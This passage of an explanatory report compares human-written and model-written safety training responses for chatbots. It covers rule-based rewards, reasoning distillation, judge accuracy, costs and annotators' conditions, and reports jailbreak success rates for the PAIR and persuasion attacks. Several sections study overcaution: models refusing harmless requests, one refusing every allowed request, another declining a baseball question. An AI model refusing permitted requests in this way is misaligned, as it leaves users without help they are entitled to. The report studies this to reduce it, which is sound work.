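| DeepSeek-R1, no special prompt | 63.0% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
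| DeepSeek-R1, prompt to watch for risks | 26.0% | 5.5% | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompt aimed at the faults | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 13.5% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o, checklist of eight kinds of harm | 7.0% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| Stock refusal, no reasoning | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

Short reasoning and even a fixed checklist worked about as well as long reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out made one of the four models very safe, but that model's coding score fell from 64 to 26, perhaps because it had learned to skip its reasoning on other tasks too.

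These figures are rough because the attacks used only 50 harmful questions, so one question changes a model's result by two percentage points. The harmless test questions and the 100 harmless training questions all came from XSTest, so the measured over-refusal is probably lower than it would be on other questions. When Zhang and colleagues left those 100 out of the training data, over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%.

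Their best prompt for DeepSeek-R1 also suits many policies poorly. It tells the model to refuse at once "without considering any alternative ways to fulfill the request" and to begin each refusal with "Sorry". For the private-messages request, this would tend to produce the hard refusal that the second line of the invented policy is meant to prevent. A developer who wants safe completions could keep the instructions against wavering and inconsistency and replace the rest with the three response modes.

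Using a larger teacher, the model that writes the reasoning, does not reliably make the student safer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) combined seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. The prompts came from STAR-41K, a larger collection from the makers of STAR-1, and each teacher received the policy for the prompt's category. The larger teachers wrote safer answers, but their students were not consistently safer. Teacher size mattered more for general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge after learning from the smallest teacher. In Zhang and colleagues' study, with the prompt aimed at the faults, reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro left a 7-billion-parameter model less safe and more likely to refuse harmless requests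 than reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did. It is therefore worth trying two or three teachers on a small batch before generating the full dataset.

Pathmanathan and Huang also found that a student model could learn to reason about safety and still behave unreliably. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. A developer who asks a repaired chatbot the flagged question only once could therefore easily get a safe answer and miss the problem, while a user who presses "regenerate" could still get an unsafe one.

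The unsafe answers seem to be remnants of the student's earlier behaviour, because the student's internal activity on them was closer to that of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore sampled eight answers and chose the one that least resembled the original model. Attack success fell by a relative 28% to 35% on average across three tests, and by 22% to 48% for students that had also been through RL. But the method requires eight answers for every one the user receives, and the SFT models' scores on the two ability tests dropped by 8% and 11%. The results also come from students that learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's model learned from its own, which may suit it better.

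### Rules and precedents

A model can recall its policy perfectly and still apply it badly. Mowshowitz accepts that deliberative alignment is good at getting a model to follow a content policy, but he fears that OpenAI is starting to treat alignment as not technically breaking written rules. He compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. He thinks this helps if the person already shares your idea of what is right and the manual expresses it precisely, but could otherwise make matters worse.

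Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower form of this objection in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. In their example, an instructor sets an assignment in which students attack a simple website that they host themselves. A model with a rule against generating cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, although the attack would harm nobody. Courts deal with such situations by reading statutes alongside precedents, which show how earlier judges applied the law. Jin and colleagues therefore replaced the detailed rules with a few worked cases and a brief instruction, such as to consider social norms and the law.

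They first put each version into the prompt, without any training. Detailed rules made all three of their models less helpful on harmless requests. A request about how to "eliminate jobs at my company", for example, can go wrong in this way because the verb sounds violent. Rules also made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 much easier to attack, raising PAIR's success rate from 44% to 78%. Cases raised it almost as much, to 72%, so most of the damage to this model seems to come from asking it to reason about safety at all, which it had little training to do. Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, became safer with either version, and slightly more so with cases.

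Jin and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on 500 examples of each kind. Their final method, CADA, uses cases with RL instead of SFT. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. PAP is an attack that uses persuasive arguments.

| Training | Llama 3, PAIR | Llama 3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| SFT on a stock refusal | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
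| SFT on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| SFT on reasoning from cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Reasoning from cases did better than reasoning from rules in every column, though sometimes by very little. Stock refusals made Deepthought far safer than any form of reasoning did, but also led both models to refuse many harmless requests. CADA avoided this problem and raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered, from 88.0% before any training to 89.1% for Llama 3 and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought.

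This is some evidence for adding cases to a policy, but weak evidence for dropping the rules. The version with cases was also much shorter and simpler, which could explain part of its advantage. CADA's further gains came from RL, and Jin and colleagues did not run the same RL with detailed rules. Their models were small, and a larger one might handle a long policy better. CADA's reward for answers to harmful requests is also narrow. It gives −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with reasoning, regardless of what else the answer gives the user. In the private-messages case, a bare refusal after some reasoning would score 1.

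Developers can use both rules and cases, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec, which includes worked examples alongside its rules. Cases are most useful where the rules leave a gap. The invented policy does not cover the frightened user who wants to find tracking software on their own phone. Developers could fill that gap with a single case in which the chatbot explains how to look for the software, because the phone is the user's own, and does not suggest confronting the partner. Flagged turns that a reviewer has resolved are a natural source of such cases, since each includes a real request, a decision and an approved answer.

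## Human-written and synthetic responses compared on the same prompts

Most of the studies so far tested one source of answers on their own prompts and models, so it is hard to tell whether it matters who wrote an answer. The closest thing to a direct test is OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). It collected two "ideal" final answers to each of about 6,700 conversations, one from human annotators and one from a model, and trained chatbots on each set.

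Every conversation ended with a user's request. Some requests were unsafe, some only looked unsafe, and others were ordinary. A simplified policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and called for a hard refusal, a soft refusal or a full answer to each request. A soft refusal, which the policy reserved for self-harm, declines the request while acknowledging how the user feels.

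### How people and the model produced the answers

The annotators had been labelling similar requests under similar instructions for several months. For each conversation, they sampled four answers from a model trained for helpfulness but not safety, and rated each answer from 1 to 7. A perfect hard refusal earned a 7, a long-winded one earned less, and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1. The annotators then wrote the ideal answer or copied in an existing one. The ideal answers became targets for SFT, and the ratings became training data for a reward model used in RL.

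For the synthetic set, a helpful-only model wrote four answers to each prompt, each with specified traits. If a request called for a hard refusal, the model might write one ideal refusal, two refusals with random faults such as a judgmental tone, and one answer with the forbidden content. A grader model and other filters checked that each answer had the intended traits, and the helpful-only model tried again if it didn't. The ideal answers again became SFT targets. The researchers still wrote the rules and labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

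### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues observed that language models grade more accurately when they answer one narrow question than when they rate a response against a whole policy. They therefore split the policy into 21 propositions, each true or false of a given response. Rules then specify which propositions should be true for each kind of response.

If the policy had called for a hard refusal in the private-messages case, human writers might have submitted the careful answer, the lecture or the bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The table shows how five of the propositions apply to each.

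| Proposition | Rule for a hard refusal | Careful answer | Lecture | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Must be true | False | False | True |
| States that it won't comply | Must be true | True | False | True |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | Must be false | True | True | False |
| Judges the user | Must be false | False | True | False |
| Contains forbidden content | Must be false | False | False | False |

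The bare refusal is ideal under these rules. The careful answer falls short because it doesn't apologize and because it offers the help that the second line of the invented policy requires. OpenAI's experiment therefore mainly tested whether people and models can give a short, polite refusal at the right moment. Writing the careful answer is harder, and people and models may not be equally good at it.

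The propositions also provide a reward for RL. Write *x* for the conversation, *y* for the answer, and φᵢ for the grader's probability that proposition *i* is true. (A few of the φᵢ instead give the probability that the answer belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal".) The total reward is

R(*x*, *y*) = R_help(*x*, *y*) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*, *y*)

R_help comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and the sum is the rule-based reward. The weights *w*ᵢ come from the synthetic answers, whose correct ranking follows from the rules. For each pair of a better and a worse answer, the loss is

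max(0, 1 + R(*x*, *y*_worse) − R(*x*, *y*_better))

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to instructions for reading the partner's messages and 0.5 to a refusal, the loss is 2.5. If the weights then subtract 3 points for forbidden content and add 1 for a clear refusal, the totals become −1.0 and 1.5, and the loss is zero. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, since there are at most 23 features for any kind of response.

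### After supervised fine-tuning

The written answers matter most at the SFT stage, before any reward is used. The figures below are for a medium-sized model, on test requests that researchers labelled by hand. F1 combines the first two columns, *a* and *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), so it is low if either is low. The last column shows how often requests that deserved a hard refusal got one in the ideal style.

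| Safety answers used in SFT | No forbidden content | Allowed requests answered | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 97.3% | 82.1 | 0.0% |
| Human | 90.9% | 88.7% | 89.8 | 53.9% |
| Synthetic | 89.7% | 90.0% | 89.9 | 56.2% |

The headings of the first two columns in the paper's appendix are evidently swapped. As printed, the model without safety data would be the safest of the three and would refuse 29% of allowed requests, which contradicts the paper's other results. The table above corrects the order, which does not affect F1.

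Training on human-written and synthetic responses produced almost the same model. The F1 scores differ by 0.1, and each has a standard error of about 1. The difference in refusal style is also well within what chance could produce.

F1 doesn't measure everything the policy requires. A model trained on outdated safety data scored 90.7, slightly above both of the others, but gave an ideal refusal only 6.7% of the time. When Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 answers, to match the number people had labelled for the synthetic method, F1 fell to 84.8 and ideal refusals nearly disappeared. They treat this as a rough estimate because different people had labelled the two sets.

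### After reinforcement learning

RL led to differences between the two models. OpenAI researchers who knew the policy well graded answers from three large models without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the test requests as ones a chatbot should answer and 70 as deserving a hard refusal.

| Safety data | No forbidden content | Allowed requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
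| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human answers and ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Synthetic answers and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model with human data never gave forbidden content, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. In one example, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, and this model apologizes and declines. The other two models explain how the runner's speed and other factors affect the attempt.

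The chatbot trained on human-written safety data had a lower F1 score than the one trained without safety data. This result reflects the test as much as the data, because most of the requests were harmless and even the model without safety training rarely went wrong on them. A second test used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, marked 14.3% of answers as unsafe for the model without safety data, 4.8% for the model trained on synthetic data and 1.2% for the model trained on human-written data. Mu and colleagues describe the last two models as comparably safe, although the one trained on synthetic data gave unsafe answers four times as often.

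The two models may differ partly because a more cautious model will always refuse more, but one further run suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation. In that run, a medium-sized model with the rule-based reward and stronger, hand-set weights avoided forbidden content 98.6% of the time, close to the 99.3% of its human-data counterpart. It still answered 87.7% of allowed requests, compared with 75.3% for the human-data model.

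### Why the human data made the model cautious

The problem came from the ratings. A reward model learns that refusing an allowed request is bad only if its training data includes such refusals with low scores. Annotators were instructed to collect varied answers to each request, but not told how often to include a refusal. Only a third of the allowed requests had a refusal among their answers. Refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer.

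The first chatbot trained with this reward refused every allowed request in the evaluation set and earned a perfect safety score. The safety ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. To repair them, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals and replaced a weaker answer to every allowed request with one of these. All the human-data results above come from the repaired version, so it was still too cautious.

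Runs on the medium-sized model help separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the reward. All these figures were measured after RL.

| Safety answers in SFT | Reward in RL | No forbidden content | Allowed requests answered | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 89.9 | 0.0% |
| Synthetic | Helpfulness only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 92.3 | 0.0% |
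| None | Helpfulness and rules | 95.8% | 88.8% | 92.2 | 61.7% |
| Synthetic | Helpfulness and rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Human | Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Human | Helpfulness, human safety ratings and rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 93.9 | 83.5% |

The last two rows use the same human answers. When the rules were added to the reward, the share of allowed requests that the chatbot answered rose 16 points, and its F1 was level with that of the fully synthetic version. The human answers therefore did not cause the chatbot to refuse so often.

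The model trained on human answers and ratings also had the highest share of ideal refusals, 93.8%, even though the grader that scored them was also used for the rule-based reward. The model learned from human ratings how to word a refusal very well, but it learned poorly when to refuse.

The second row shows that ordinary RL can undo the refusal style a model learns from replacement responses. After SFT on synthetic answers, the model refused in the ideal style 56.2% of the time. After RL with a reward for helpfulness alone, it never did, probably because that reward favours refusals that offer the user more. The synthetic answers still had some lasting effect, since the model remained safer than one that was never trained on them, although the two runs also used different prompts for RL.

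### How fair the comparison is

The annotators' "human" answers may include text written by a model. Llama 2's annotators had to write their own answers, but OpenAI's could paste in text from a model, and could even give that model a system prompt asking for perfect refusals. Mu and colleagues do not report how many did so. If most did, the experiment compared model answers chosen by people with model answers chosen by software, and a tie is not very surprising. The result would still be useful to a developer whose staff work from drafts, but it would reveal little about unaided writing.

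The human and synthetic data also had different targets, because the human data followed people's judgement of which type of response each request should get, while the synthetic data followed automatic labels. People agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for full answers, 90% for hard refusals and 96% for soft refusals. Weighting these rates by the number of requests of each type shows that the two sets had different targets for about 12% of requests.

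Another weakness is that the automatic evaluation, the only one available for the SFT stage, could favour the synthetic answers. It used the same propositions as the synthetic pipeline, and its grader had helped to select those answers. PolicyMem's assessor similarly approved nearly all the rewrites that it had trained a model to produce. A tie on this test could therefore hide a small advantage for the human answers. However, the researchers used new prompts for the evaluation, and after RL the synthetic version scored higher in their own blind grading (F1 of 97.1) than with the automatic grader (94.4). But the two evaluations used different requests, and the human graders worked on the project.

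The main limit on this result is the kind of answer tested. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4 but finds it harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. A reply to someone worried about a distant partner is more like that essay than a one-line refusal. Yuan and colleagues have since moved OpenAI's targets towards safe completions, which would score lower under these rules for hard refusals.

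Soft refusals were the closest thing to such answers in the experiment. The synthetic version handled their style poorly at first, but improved after training on a larger share of self-harm requests. Even then, the standard was narrow. In one printed example, a user asks how to end their life, and the reply is sympathetic, suggests a mental health professional, and finishes with "Unfortunately, I cannot help with that request." Under the rules, this reply is ideal, though a clinician might well object to ending the conversation there.

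A better test would first set the intended response to each request. Trained people would then write answers without a model, and a current model would answer the same requests under the same policy. Two chatbots, one trained on each set of answers, would go through RL with the same reward, and outside experts would grade them. The requests should include many like the private-messages case.

### Newer comparisons

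A search found no newer study that comes as close to this comparison. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had suitable material for such a comparison, because human annotators, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all corrected chatbot answers under shared principles, for a training set of about 50,000 examples. But the researchers pooled the corrections to train a small model that revises other models' answers, and their main results don't separate the three sources.

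The closest recent result seems to favour synthetic text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that, in one condition, fine-tuning on human data raised the harmfulness scores of two Llama models by 1.93 and 0.90 points, while synthetic data raised them by only 0.06 and 0.01. The suggested reason is that human text pulls a model further from its usual way of writing, which erases some of its earlier safety training. However, the experiment measured damage to the models' existing safety, not what models learn from safe answers. Synthetic data also did severe damage when it came from small language models.

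Other studies vary something other than who wrote the responses. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of the target responses, and generated the natural-sounding ones with a model that had to analyse why each request was harmful. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) varied who wrote the requests. With the same model writing the answers, training on human-written requests produced better chatbots than training on model-written ones. This result is encouraging for work on flagged turns, where real users have already written the requests.

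### How consistently people apply a policy

Someone has to check whether the answers fit the policy, whether a person or a model wrote them. Trained people can miss things that seem obvious to the people who wrote the policy. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. A writer in Lisbon who gave a Portuguese number would create the same problem, because a chatbot trained on that answer may give the number to everyone.

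Mu and colleagues blame instructions that leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own preferences. Under the paper's rules, soft refusals should not name specific resources. This prevents responses from giving hotline numbers for the wrong country, but it also leaves every user without a number. By October 2025, OpenAI was adding crisis hotlines to ChatGPT. A rule can be as mistaken as an annotator, but it is quicker to change because the new version applies to all the data at once. New instructions to annotators may mean discarding old labels and collecting more.

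The rule-based reward can also compensate for safety data labeled under outdated guidelines. After RL, a medium-sized model trained on such data answered only 80.1% of allowed requests. Adding the reward raised this to 90.8%, and the model also became slightly safer.

People often disagree even when they only have to compare two answers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained experts and annotators hired from the public judged 209 pairs, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers in only 4.5%. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64% of pairs but with the public annotators on only 44%. A judge model's agreement with humans therefore depends a great deal on which humans it is compared with, and a developer should use the people who know the policy best.

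### How accurate a judge model is

The performance of OpenAI's graders depended heavily on their size. The table shows how many of the yes-or-no questions each grader got right, and how often the reward based on its answers was higher for a flawed response than for the ideal one. The largest grader was about the size of GPT-4.

| Grader | Questions right | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, allowed requests |
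|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 94% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader performed worse than chance, but the reward built on it ranked refusals fairly well. The grader made most of its mistakes on allowed requests, so chatbots trained with weaker graders were about as safe as the others but refused more harmless requests. A developer who tests a small grader only on harmful requests would miss these mistakes.

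The largest grader recognised threatening language 99.6% of the time and forbidden content 96.9% of the time, but even it was right only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate. Safe completions depend heavily on that last judgement. In the private-messages case, such a grader would reliably detect instructions for spying, but would be less reliable at detecting that the advice about talking to the partner was useless.

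Later models do well on simpler labels. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that combines images and text, reports that GPT-4o matched the majority view of human annotators on 94% of labels for the severity of harm and on 92% of labels for responses. Raw agreement can flatter a judge when nearly every item has the same label, so the benchmark also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

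Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose 95% of answers are relevant to the question, and two raters each say "relevant" 95% of the time at random. They will agree on 90.5% of the answers. If they actually agree on 96.5%, kappa is only 0.06/0.095, or 0.63. The benchmark's kappa for relevance was also 0.63, and most of its answers were relevant. Its kappa for severity was 0.90. Developers checking replacement responses face the same problem, since most answers in a good batch will be acceptable and a judge that approved everything would look accurate.

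It is also easier to compare two chatbots than to check a single answer. Human reviewers broadly confirmed the automatic grader's result in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but that result was averaged over thousands of answers, so many individual errors cancelled out. When an automatic grader filters training data, each error either keeps a bad response or discards a good one.

### Joint annotation by people and GPT-4

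In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and 28 human annotators label 265,000 question-answer pairs for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. GPT-4 proposed and explained each label, and one of the annotators then accepted or changed it.

GPT-4 also did the first inspection, checking 20% of each batch. If fewer than 80% of those labels passed, the whole batch was relabeled. Human inspectors then sampled 10% of what remained, and the researchers sampled 5 to 10% of the final batch. The pass mark was 85% at both of these stages. Human inspection had become the main bottleneck in an earlier version of the process.

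Agreement between any two groups of raters, including GPT-4, ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 86.2% of labels, slightly more than the crowd workers did (83.8%). Ji and colleagues say the joint process greatly improved consistency, but they give no figure for people working alone, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Some of it may also be an illusion. People who start from the same proposal will tend to agree with one another even when it is wrong, and sending back batches that GPT-4 rejects pulls the labels further towards its judgments. In *Value FULCRA* (2023), three people labelled 200 examples with the human values involved, first from scratch and later by revising GPT-4's labels. They agreed much more when revising. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4's labels were good, and the annotators did find most of them reasonable, but deference to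 GPT-4's labels would have produced the same result. To distinguish better labelling from deference, a developer can have people label a random sample without seeing the model's proposal, then check whether the joint labels are closer to the experts' labels than these independent ones are.

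## Cost, and how people and models share the work

Checks like these take people's time, and when a model writes the replacement responses, that time can cost far more than the writing. If a developer needs *N* responses, the total cost is

C = F + N(w + r·v)

*F* is the fixed cost of the policy, the guidelines or prompts, and a test set. *w* is the cost of writing one response, *r* is the share of responses that somebody reviews, and *v* is the cost of one review.

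### The cost of 10,000 responses

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the pay that platforms advertise for training AI. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for red-teaming and AI safety work open to US residents was $90 an hour, with medians of $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery. Workers may earn less than the advertised rate, and the developer also pays the platform's margin.

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2.

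The other inputs are assumptions:

- A person takes 20 minutes to write a response and 5 minutes to review one. At $90 an hour, *w* is $30 and *v* is $7.50.
- A second person reviews every human-written response.
- The model reads 10,000 tokens of policy and conversation and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, so *w* is $0.16.
- *F* is $20,000 in every case.

| Writer | Share reviewed | Writing | Review | Total, with fixed cost | Hours of writing and review |
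|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | $300,000 | $75,000 | $395,000 | 4,167 |
| Model | None | $1,600 | $0 | $21,600 | 0 |
| Model | 5% | $1,600 | $3,750 | $25,350 | 42 |
| Model | 100% | $1,600 | $75,000 | $96,600 | 833 |

The human-written set would cost about $228,000 at Mercor's rate and $645,000 at AfterQuery's. Even at $20 an hour, it would cost about $103,000, more than four times as much as the model-written set with 5% human review at that wage.

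Twenty minutes may be too short. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes a Mercor project in which each task took several hours. Those workers also had to invent the user's question and write detailed criteria for a good answer. A flagged turn already comes with a real question, but a difficult conversation could still easily take two hours, and at that pace the writing alone would cost $1.8 million.

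The token count is uncertain too, because reasoning models can produce many tokens before they answer. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on a coding test at one effort setting and $44.70 at the highest. If the writer model produced 20,000 tokens per response instead of 2,000, the 10,000 responses would cost $8,800.

Choosing a cheaper writer model saves little. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), so writing the whole set with it would cost $20. The $1,580 saved would pay for about 210 reviews, and a weaker model could easily need more extra reviews than that.

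The fixed cost always includes some human work. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for instance, needed 518 hand-labelled answers. In the example, *F* makes up most of the cost of the model-written set with 5% review, so a developer with only 500 flagged turns would not save money by using a model. At the same rates, people would write and review 500 responses for $18,750, which is less than the assumed fixed cost alone.

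### When the policy changes

Suppose the developer adds a line to the invented policy that allows the chatbot to explain how to find tracking software on the user's own phone, and this affects 200 of the 10,000 responses. Having people rewrite and review those 200 would cost $7,500. A model could regenerate them for $32, and having people check them all would add $1,500.

The difference in cost grows when a policy change affects more of the responses. If a developer moved from hard refusals to safe completions, as OpenAI did, nearly every refusal in the set would be out of date. Rewriting and reviewing all 10,000 responses by hand would cost another $375,000, while a model could regenerate them for $1,600 plus the cost of checking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes synthetic data as "far cheaper and easier to iterate on" than human data.

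The checking is easy to underestimate. A random 5% sample of the whole set would contain only about 10 of the 200 responses affected by the tracking-software rule, so reviewers should check the affected responses separately. Regenerating everything also invalidates earlier approvals, because the model may word a response differently and introduce a new fault. For a narrow change, regenerating only the affected responses is safer, but someone has to find them first. Either way, people must also update the test set, because the old one would mark some correct answers as wrong.

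### Pay, exposure and conditions

The formula leaves out how the work affects the people who do it. They have to read each unsafe answer they replace or review, often along with the conversation that led to it.

Many of these workers earn far less than $90 an hour. Kenyan contractors earned under $2 an hour picking out violent and abusive material for OpenAI, according to a 2023 Time investigation cited by The Nation (2025). In the United States, GlobalLogic contractors who rate and moderate the output of Google's Gemini earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to daily.dev's summary of a Guardian report.

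That report, Bansal's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (2025), follows Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst" expecting to write, but instead rated and moderated AI output. In the passage that Briefly reproduces, she sometimes had to flag violent and sexually explicit material, mostly text, and she says she received no warning or consent form when she started.

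Advertised wages can also overstate what workers earn per hour, because some of their hours are unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, some of whom had to identify violent or otherwise inappropriate responses. Outlier did not pay contractors for most of the time they spent in training and meetings. The Communications Workers of America report on US data workers also lists unpaid training, along with a lack of mental health protections. Workers who learn the guidelines without pay bear part of the developer's fixed cost.

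*‘In the end, you feel blank’* (Stephens, 2026) reports that only two of the eight annotation and moderation companies the Guardian spoke to in India said they provided psychological support. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data workers, said some content moderators may escape psychological harm, but she had yet to see evidence of it. Some moderators watch abusive material for hours, while people who write replacement responses mostly read text, so the harm to them may be smaller.

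The jobs overlap, however. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) studies moderation, data labelling and red-teaming as one kind of content work. Red-teamers, who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, also have to write from an attacker's point of view. Llama 2's annotators did this and also wrote the safe answers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teaming with the work of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and suggests adapting the ways people in those jobs protect their mental health.

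Companies dispute some of the criticism. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected replies to a report on moderators and data labellers by Equidem, a labour rights group. Meta said it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Remotasks, a platform for data work, pointed to an anonymous hotline, and ByteDance did not respond. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation.

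Scale AI responded to similar complaints by telling AFP that it offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline, and that it pays at least the local minimum wage (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025).

Outsiders can't easily check these replies, because non-disclosure agreements keep many workers from describing their conditions. Some workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines told Equidem that they had faced retaliation for organising. Others have organised anyway. Kenyan labellers formed the Data Labelers Association, the subject of Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026). SOMO reports that workers at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike in January 2026.

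Having a model write the responses reduces this exposure. In the worked example, with 5% review, people read 500 conversations instead of 10,000. But if the developer sends people only the most disturbing cases, each hour of the remaining work becomes harder, and a few reviewers may do most of it. Those reviewers need shorter shifts and more support than you would expect from the total hours.

### Editing model drafts

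A developer can also have a model write a draft and a person improve it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe how NVIDIA organized this for general requests, with more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries:

1. A model answers a request.
2. Three to five people each write 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful the answer is and why.
3. The researchers keep the three comments that agree most closely, because outliers tended to be mistaken.
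4. Someone else edits the answer to address the comments, and summarizes the changes.

The researchers skipped answers that most annotators considered perfectly helpful, because they need no edits, and answers that most considered not helpful at all, because they need a complete rewrite. A flagged turn that explains how to read a partner's messages would usually need a complete rewrite, so it makes more sense for people to edit a new draft from a writer model than to edit the flagged turn.

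In the private-messages case, the draft might contain only a refusal and a mention of privacy. A reviewer could comment, "Declining is right, but the response doesn't address the weeks of distance." The editor would then add an offer to help the user start a conversation, which takes less effort than writing the whole response.

At first, many of NVIDIA's editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they personally disliked. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because deleting text is easier than writing it. This habit would be especially damaging with safety responses, because a hurried editor could delete the helpful part and leave a hard refusal.

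Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the human edits improved the answers. They used the comments and edits to train one model to comment and another to edit, then tested these models on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests. The model that wrote the drafts scored 85.0 by itself. Sampling 16 answers and keeping the one that a reward model rated highest raised the score to 88.5. Producing eight drafts, editing each using 16 useful comments and keeping the best raised it to 91.0, with about the same number of generated tokens.

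Editing therefore gained 2.5 points over choosing among drafts, and the 95% confidence intervals barely touch. A small human evaluation also favored editing. On 44 usable requests, the annotators preferred the edited system's answer 16 times and the original model's 7 times, and rated the rest about equal. This evidence is weaker because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and because the comparison was with a single unedited answer, not the best of 16.

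The comments helped on difficult requests. On Arena Hard, an editing model trained without them scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited drafts, while a comparable model trained with them scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the model trained without comments did better. This suggests having reviewers write down what is wrong with a difficult safety response before anyone edits it.

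Training the drafting model on edited versions of its own drafts also raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4, without any comments or edits when the model was used. However, the researchers did not train a copy on the best of 16 unedited drafts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the editing. They also removed unsafe requests from the dataset, and a gain on programming questions may not carry over to answering a worried partner.

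Choosing between drafts is the cheaper option when people do the work. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, cites an estimate of up to $0.67 for a person to judge which of two answers is better. At that rate, judging a pair of drafts for each of the 10,000 flagged turns would cost up to $6,700. But choosing doesn't help if both drafts lecture the user.

### Auditing samples and writing the hard cases

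Reviewing a small random sample mainly helps measure how often the writer model fails. Suppose 2% of its 10,000 responses, or 200, are faulty. A 5% sample of 500 responses would contain about 10 of them, and the other 190 would stay in the training data. If reviewers found 10 faults in the sample, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

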